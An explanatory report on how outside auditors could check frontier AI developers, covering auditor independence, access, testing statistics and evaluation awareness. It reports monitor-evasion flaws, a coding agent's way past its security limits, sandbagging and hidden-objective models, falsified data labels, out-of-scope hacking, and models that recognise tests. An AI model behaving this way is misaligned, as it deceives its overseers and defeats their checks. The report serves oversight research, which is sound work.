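A private auditor is the quickest to arrange because it needs no new institution. The FRONTIER Act uses one for the yearly compliance audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. Calder therefore couldn't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it could hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

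With an industry-funded standards body, Calder would pay the same levy whatever its auditor found, so it could not punish a harsh auditor by withholding a fee. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would also have a say over releases. The body's board is the weak point, because if the largest developers controlled it, they could together punish a harsh auditor.

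The US government already has an evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce. It tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent before and after release and found two new vulnerabilities that could have let attackers impersonate users under certain conditions. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which relies on OpenAI's account.

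CAISI doesn't depend on OpenAI for money, but because the present scheme is voluntary, it needs OpenAI's permission to test the company's models. CAISI also answers to politicians, who could press it to test quickly if they badly want American companies to win, or slowly if they dislike a particular company.

On conflict of interest alone, the levy and the government evaluator look better than the two arrangements that let the developer pick its own examiner. But Congress's main proposal relies on licensed IVOs, so controlling that conflict depends heavily on the licence.

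### How the FRONTIER Act would license assessors

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, an organisation that wants a licence would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce. The plan would have to set out the organisation's tests and methods, how it will prescribe corrections and check that developers make them, and how it will keep up with new technology. The organisation would also have to name its subcontractors and describe its staff's technical qualifications.

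The Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding that the applicant has demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. No plan could literally ensure this, because an assessor can recommend a filter but can't install one.

The Under Secretary would also write the conflict-of-interest rules. IVOs would have to report where their money comes from and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. But the bill does not specify whether an IVO that earned all its income from five AI companies would count as independent of the industry. For compliance audits, the bill expressly bans payment that depends on results. Section 5, which covers IVOs, contains no such ban, although the Under Secretary could add one by regulation.

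Section 5 also has no rule about dismissing an IVO. Suppose Calder's IVO reports in March that Harrier's safeguards are inadequate. Calder could end the contract and hire a different licensed IVO for the next report. Calder couldn't hide the March report, because the Under Secretary would already have it, but the other IVOs would see that the firm that wrote it had lost the contract.

The bill requires the government to revoke an IVO's licence for any of several reasons, including a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence and obsolete methods. The most important reason is that a model the IVO verified turns out not to have acceptable safeguards, even if nobody has been hurt.

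An assessor that reported the fault can keep its licence if it shows that the corrections it recommended would have been adequate and that the failure was due to the developer's inaction, not to any flaw in its own work. For example, the IVO keeps its licence if it told Calder to put an adequate filter on the business channel and Calder never did. It loses the licence if the filter it recommended would not have stopped the attack, even though it gave a warning.

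This exception is sensible because without it an assessor would have a reason to keep quiet about a fault it had missed the first time. But it may also encourage IVOs to list every fault they can imagine, with a correction for each, because that is the easiest way to protect themselves. A developer who receives 300 recommendations will struggle to see which few matter. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments could deal with this by making assessors rank their findings.

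The licence matters more because the bill removes most other penalties for careless work. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A negligent IVO would owe nothing, and a company that lost $2 billion of property could not sue even if the IVO had been dishonest.

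The argument for immunity is that a small nonprofit could not survive one claim for a disaster on that scale, and few insurers would want to cover it. But immunity would leave the threat of losing their licences as almost the only check on IVOs, and an official with only two or three licensed IVOs will be reluctant to close one down.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters how auditors are chosen, paid and checked comes from Indian factories. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state's pollution control board. In *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the plants no longer choose and pay the auditors.

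The old system had safeguards that would seem reasonable in an AI bill. Auditors worked in four-person teams with specified scientific degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and the board could void its reports on other plants.

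None of this had made the audits reliable. Plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a project report on the same experiment, estimates that a proper audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Some of the most reputable auditors told the researchers they had cut back or closed their audit business because nobody could produce accurate reports at a profit.

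The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. The researchers left about half of them in the old system and gave the rest a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $960) in the first year.
- Independent technical teams made unannounced return visits after a random 20% of audit visits and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
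- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched those return visits. The most accurate third of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate third 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also made return visits to a sample of plants in the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. The false readings tended to be just under that limit. For dust and smoke particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the readings from the return visits.

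Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from bringing in more honest people.

About six months after the last audit visits, plants in the new system polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The drop was modest but real. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties from the regulator, cut their emissions most.

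Duflo and colleagues also arranged for retired officials to make extra inspections at a randomly chosen half of the plants, which raised inspections from roughly two to four a year. The inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary analysis pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think this was because an inspection was still several steps away from any punishment. If so, more frequent assessments of AI developers may achieve little while an unfavourable opinion carries no penalty.

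### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old audit system is uncomfortably similar to the FRONTIER Act's. In both, the company picks and pays a government-approved auditor, and the threat of losing that approval is supposed to keep the auditor honest. AI regulators would be better informed and have far fewer companies to watch, which should help, but licensing auditors still looks like weak protection on its own.

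The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the researchers introduced three of them together and then added accuracy pay for all the auditors in the reformed system. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply in other industries.

The most serious difference is that a chimney's emissions have a true value, so a second team can measure them a week later and show that the auditor was wrong. Nobody can measure whether Harrier's safeguards are "adequate" in this way, so paying assessors for accuracy would be hard. A second team could still recheck part of the work by repeating a fifth of the tests on the same version of Harrier and seeing whether it also breaks into 14 networks. The government could also hide a known fault in a test system and see which assessors find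 it.

Random assignment would be less random with five developers and three assessors, but it would keep its main benefit, because an assessor whom Calder did not choose and can't dismiss has much less reason to please Calder.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. The bill does not make these rechecks regular, random or compulsory, though a determined Under Secretary could make them so in practice. Random assignment would be harder to add, because the bill requires the developer to "retain" an IVO, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow". Congress would probably have to write random assignment into the Act.

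### Aircraft, company accounts and social media

People usually cite Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning against letting a manufacturer help certify its own product. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Boeing selected, paid and managed them. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report in 2020, 39% of those who answered an internal Boeing survey in 2016 perceived potential undue pressure. Congress then required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work.

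Delegation was only part of the problem. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS, and those officials were government employees. A public evaluator that depends on the company for its facts can also get the answer wrong. The FAA also had reasons to delegate, since Boeing had far more engineers who understood the aircraft. The gap in expertise between AI regulators and AI companies is even wider.

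The United States regulates the auditors of public companies but lets the companies choose and pay them. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which created a nonprofit corporation to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

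The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year (Article 37). The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after it. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

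These rules are more detailed than the FRONTIER Act's, but the company still chooses who examines it, and the ten-year limit is long. Even Gujarat's three-year limit on auditors didn't help much. European audits may be easier for outsiders to check than AI audits, because anybody can open a social media app and compare what they see with the auditor's description, whereas only insiders can look at an unreleased AI model.

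### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have carried out the pledge differently.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

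Anthropic's own criteria seem to support the same conclusion. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they include owning no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may meet these criteria on a strict reading, but it would still find it awkward to tell the public that its partner's product is dangerous.

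METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is stronger. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to the redactions without revealing the withheld information, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

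Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Not all of its evaluators can publish freely, though. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

METR has also used its freedom to criticise Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic risk report on AI automating research, and said it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". One of its criticisms was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. To its credit, Anthropic still brought METR in five months later.

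In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators who rely on employees for leads will learn less if those employees are afraid to talk.

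On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so employees can't rely on Apollo to keep a report private. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

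Under the publication terms, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about internal-only models. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

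OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord. That claim is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's observation that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. By that description, OpenAI has arranged some useful research but not yet a compliance audit.

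Both programmes are voluntary. METR can criticise Anthropic publicly, but Anthropic has no legal duty to give it access again the following year.

### Too few auditors

Most of the capable evaluators are small nonprofits, and there is no settled way to fund them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists, and has since announced further funding for work that includes risk assessments and incident investigations. Donations avoid the worst conflict of interest, but evaluators still need access to the models, which the developers control.

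The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how scarce auditors are. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent two days on site at OpenAI, and later visits brought the total to six days. The team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it described as "significantly worse" than human researchers'.

CAISI, the government's evaluator, is small too. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, Congress allowed it up to $10 million. A developer counts as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act only if it has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. That averages about $3.3 billion a year, more than 300 times what Congress allowed CAISI.

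The audits need not take many people. Six auditors at each of five very large developers would total 30, and METR and Apollo already supply 12 between them. But auditors must understand frontier models, and most other people who do either work for the developers or could earn much more there.

A shortage of qualified auditors also weakens almost every safeguard discussed above. With only three qualified organisations, a developer that rotates auditors regularly soon returns to the same one, and the only people able to recheck an assessment may be the assessor's close colleagues. Scarce auditors can also charge more, which would hurt new companies most.

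The FRONTIER Act's allowance for the shortage could backfire. The duty to retain an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can accept a client. If no applicant proves its independence, the duty never begins. If only one does, the duty will eventually apply to every very large developer, even if that IVO can accept only one of them.

Subcontracting may ease the problem. For example, a licensed IVO could hire a specialist to test for biological risks. The IVO would remain responsible for the result, and the specialist would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on and how independent they are.

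### A checklist for independence

For each question below, "yes" is the reassuring answer. The table applies the questions to the best of the voluntary arrangements and to the IVO that the FRONTIER Act would require.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | IVO under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone other than the developer choose the auditor? | No | Partly; the developer picks from a licensed list |
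| Does the auditor's income come from elsewhere? | Yes, though Anthropic supplies access and equipment | Probably not |
| Is the auditor free of other work with the developer? | No, but METR's other teams can't see the embedded team's work | Depends on rules the Under Secretary has yet to write |
| Is the auditor safe from dismissal after a harsh report? | No | No |
| Can the auditor report without the developer's approval? | Yes, with narrow redactions it can dispute in public | Yes, to the government; the developer can redact the public copy |
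| Can staff speak to the auditor freely? | Largely; Anthropic encourages them to share information | The developer must give access to personnel, but the bill does not promise private interviews |
| Does a second team recheck some of the work? | Nobody requires it | Only if the Under Secretary orders it |
| Does careless work cost the auditor anything? | Its reputation | Its licence, but almost never damages |

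## Carrying out the audit: access, tests and what they can show

Even a completely independent auditor can miss a fault by testing the wrong version of Harrier or running too few tests to see a rare failure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the most detailed descriptions of how to carry out an audit. Its many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who could expect more work if governments adopted the proposal but also know from experience what goes wrong.

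### Fixing the claims

Before asking for any documents, the auditor needs to know what it is checking. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building the audit around the developer's own safety claims, which the auditor then tries to verify or falsify. Suppose the two sides settle on these claims:

- With its filter off, Harrier breaks into no more than 14 of the 50 practice networks.
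- The filter runs everywhere customers use Harrier, and stops at least 95% of attack requests.
- Only 30 employees can reach Harrier's weights.

The weakness of this approach is that auditors check only the claims Calder makes. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and to widen the audit if they find something unexpected. They also suggest that auditors write down the tests and the criteria for success before seeing any results, so that neither side can change them afterwards.

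### Getting access

With black-box access, the auditor sends Harrier requests and reads the replies, much as a customer would, but can also try several versions and switch the filter off. Grey-box access also lets the auditor see part of the model's inner workings and samples of the training and testing logs. White-box access lets the auditor examine everything, including the weights.

Companies worry that deep access will leak their secrets to rivals. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tried one solution at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

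Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish freely. Only METR has reached the top tier, which gives it access like an employee's.

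The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because if Calder could watch the tests or keep the questions, it could train the next Harrier on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to train on the questions, and suggest that auditors plant recognisable dummy data among them to detect a broken promise later. If Calder refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as is established practice in other kinds of audit.

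### Records and interviews

The auditor now reads Calder's test logs, release checklists, incident reports and records of who decided what. It also checks that the version of Harrier in the test logs is the one customers use, with the same filter settings and tools.

An auditor can do all of this correctly and still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat one part of a company as if it represented the whole. Developers keep many versions of a model, and the best-known one is often the best controlled. Suppose an engineer mentions in an interview that her team uses an unfiltered copy of Harrier that has permission to change Calder's own servers. No document that Calder supplied lists this copy, and a month of testing the public version would not have revealed it.

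This is why *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives priority to what happens inside the company. It recommends starting with how developers monitor their internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they behave as their developers intend.

### Testing with the safeguards off, then on

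Testing Harrier without its filter shows how much harm it could do if the filter failed. The result depends on how hard the tester tries. Calder gave Harrier one attempt at each practice network and recorded 14 break-ins. The auditor gives it ten attempts at each, along with better hacking tools, and records 23. Nobody lied, but Calder's claim is false because a real attacker would also try more than once.

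The auditor then switches the filter back on. It stops 97 of 100 ordinary attack requests, which is better than Calder claimed. A skilled hacker who can rephrase each request after a refusal gets 40 of the same 100 through. Both results are accurate, but Calder never said what kind of attacker the claim covered. This is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test safeguards under strong pressure.

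The pilot at OpenAI shows how much a small outside team can find at this stage. With two researchers and three weeks, METR and Redwood discovered a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get past its security limits and act with all of the user's permissions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An audit needs a return visit, because without one it relies on the developer's word for the most important question, whether the flaws have been fixed.

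### Security and the report

The filter results would not matter if someone stole the weights. Calder's access list has 30 names, as claimed, but the auditor finds a backup copy that 400 employees can open. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public service well and leave its internal storage exposed. They add that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. Ordinary security-testing firms can do much of this part of the audit, which helps with the shortage of AI specialists.

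Before the report is final, Calder can correct factual errors and supply evidence the auditor missed, but it should not negotiate the conclusions. The report should state which versions the auditor tested and when, how much access it had, and what it did not examine. It should also state which changes to Harrier or its filter would make the findings outdated. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

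The OpenAI pilot fell short on this last step. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. Both organisations expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors could both report that they "found no serious problems" after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence to place in such a finding.

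| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible from (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some documents; key staff | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas it did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
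| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Tricks that nobody has thought of yet | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's statements on trust. It could reasonably conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms, for example, that staff followed the release procedure. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and its proposers think the United States and China might need something like it to check each other's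 compliance with an AI agreement.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The dates for the two highest levels depend on heavy investment beginning soon. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain.

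Current practice is uneven. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. That is too short even for a typical AAL-1 audit. METR's work inside Anthropic looks much closer to AAL-2, but it can't reach AAL-3 while METR has no access to the architecture of Anthropic's models.

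AAL-2 may also be too low for a release gate. An auditor at that level assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. That is fairly reasonable when the company has volunteered, but a company that could lose billions of dollars from a failed audit has a much stronger reason to hide things. Brundage and colleagues recommend higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at those levels.

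### What better access buys

Researchers can measure the value of access by giving auditors a model with a hidden fault that the researchers know about but the auditors don't. Anthropic's 2025 exercise, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, was an early blind test of this kind. Later researchers have made the test harder by adding models with no hidden fault, which auditors may wrongly flag, and have repeated it on many more models.

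*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of one of the harder games, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran with Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI. One team prepared five models. Two of them secretly did worse on some tests than they could have, and the other three were harmless but behaved oddly. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were underperforming.

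In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could question the models and read signals from inside them, but could not train them. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the underperformers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They caught the underperformer they had missed, but still judged only two of the five correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

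So the extra access helped, but not enough. The false accusations would be a serious problem in a mandatory scheme, because a regulator relying on those auditors would have blocked three harmless models. However, the game was meant to be difficult, and the first team built its models to fool the auditors, who had mostly succeeded in an easier practice round. Taylor and colleagues also caution that one group of auditors and ten models, including those in the practice round, are too few to estimate how often such audits work.

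*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study. The researchers used four combinations of training methods to make 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent acted as the auditor and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

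With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write a large and varied set of prompts, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but were little help or reduced success on the harder ones. One of these tools, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

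White-box access may still be worthwhile. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools turned up useful evidence that the agent ignored, lost among irrelevant results or failed to turn into the right guess. Human specialists might do better, although they can't usually submit ten different conclusions.

The tools also helped find different faults. An automated tool that stages long conversations helped the agent spot excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 using chat alone. For a hidden behaviour about animal welfare, chat alone succeeded in 60 investigations and the automated tool in 37. An audit that relies on one method will therefore repeatedly miss some faults.

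### How many clean runs are enough?

Some failures are so rare that an auditor may not see one, so a clean record does not rule them out. Suppose Harrier deletes a customer's files without asking in a fraction *p* of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that the auditor sees no such deletion in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model completes *n* test runs without a failure, the auditor by convention rules out any failure rate that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the limit is about 1%. A model that failed 1% of the time would get through all 300 runs about 4.9% of the time.

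| Clean runs | Supports a failure rate below | Failures that could remain in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

Calder's safety case rested on 5,000 recorded sessions in which Harrier never tried to attack an outside computer. By the 3/*n* rule, this shows with 95% confidence that Harrier would make at most about one attempt in 1,667 sessions, or 60 a year at Calder's rate of use. The assessor's figure of 50 a year was slightly lower and corresponds to about 92% confidence. To meet the regulator's limit at 95% confidence, Calder would have needed 90,000 sessions without an attempt, compared with 75,000 on the assessor's figure.

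One failure in 300 runs raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, which gives a developer a reason to repeat the test until it produces no failures. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs without a failure, so a developer who tries three batches of 100 has about a 75% chance of at least one clean batch to show the auditor. The auditor therefore needs to see every batch, which is another reason to agree on the tests in advance.

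Checking the results also takes a lot of time. A person who spent five minutes on each of 30,000 runs would need 2,500 hours, so auditors usually have software do most of the checking. But if the software detects only half of the failures, finding none in 30,000 runs supports a failure rate below 1 in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000. The runs also need to cover a variety of tasks, because running the same ten tasks 3,000 times each reveals a lot about those tasks but little about how the model would handle others.

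### When the test differs from real use

The 3/*n* rule applies only to the conditions of the test, so a limit found under one set of instructions may not hold under another. In Apollo's work on GPT-6 Astra, the model had the opportunity to falsify data labels in a simulated research task. When the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would cause, it produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, which supports a rate below about 1 in 6,700. In the ordinary version of the task, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate roughly 11 times that limit.

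UK AISI found a larger gap when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated world. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. An auditor who tested only with the more explicit instructions would have reported a rate about 30 times too low for a customer who left them out.

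Auditors can reduce this problem by testing many versions of each task, including carelessly worded ones, and by reporting the worst result as well as the average, but they can't try every instruction that millions of customers will write.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Some models behave better, or show less ability, when they detect a test. If Harrier recognised every test and deleted files only in real use, 30,000 clean runs would give auditors no information about the danger to customers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives evaluation awareness as one of three reasons why testing the finished model from outside is not enough.

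Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model remarks in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. The OpenAI card gives these rates for several models, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives them for six more, all with public weights. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, gives a rate for the company's Claude Mythos Preview based on the model's internal activity instead of its remarks.

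| Model | Setting | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage | 41.1%, or 50.6% at its highest reasoning setting |
| GPT-5.5 | The same tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulation of everyday coding work | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same simulation | 2.8% |
| Several models | The real coding work behind the simulation | 0.76% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behaviour tests | About 29%, from internal activity |
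| Six open-weight models | A set of questions called MASK | 6.1% at most, nearly all of it ambiguous |

These rates depend heavily on the test as well as the model, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the companies. They are also probably too low, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model was significant and "not always verbalized". Later that month, it found that another of its models, Sonnet 5, remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier ones had.

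A fall in how often models remark on being tested isn't necessarily good news. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that the model made such remarks less often than its predecessor, although other analysis suggested that it could often recognise a test without saying so. He predicted that later versions would get better at spotting tests and mention them less.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, questioned models directly rather than relying on spontaneous remarks. They showed 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and agent work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested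 from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

This measures whether a model can spot a test when someone asks. It doesn't show that the model would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had at most a small effect on their answers. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that awareness was not distorting the results for Opus 4.6 much, but implied that this could change.

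One response is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra write that step while another model simulated the tools. Astra received 34 flags for seriously unwanted behaviour, such as getting around security controls, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge model shown the real and simulated versions side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. Astra still mentioned being tested more than ten times as often as the models in the original work had.

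Auditors can also exclude the runs in which a model shows awareness of being tested and see whether the result changes. When OpenAI did this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so open awareness does not explain the improvement. Excluding runs shrinks the sample, however. If a model showed awareness in 50.6% of runs, as in Apollo's tests, an auditor with 300 failure-free runs would keep about 148 of them, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to 2%. The sample would also still include runs in which the model recognised the test without showing it.

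To deal with silent recognition, researchers can suppress the internal signals associated with it and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which the behaviour changed. Outside auditors need white-box access to do this, which most auditors today don't have.

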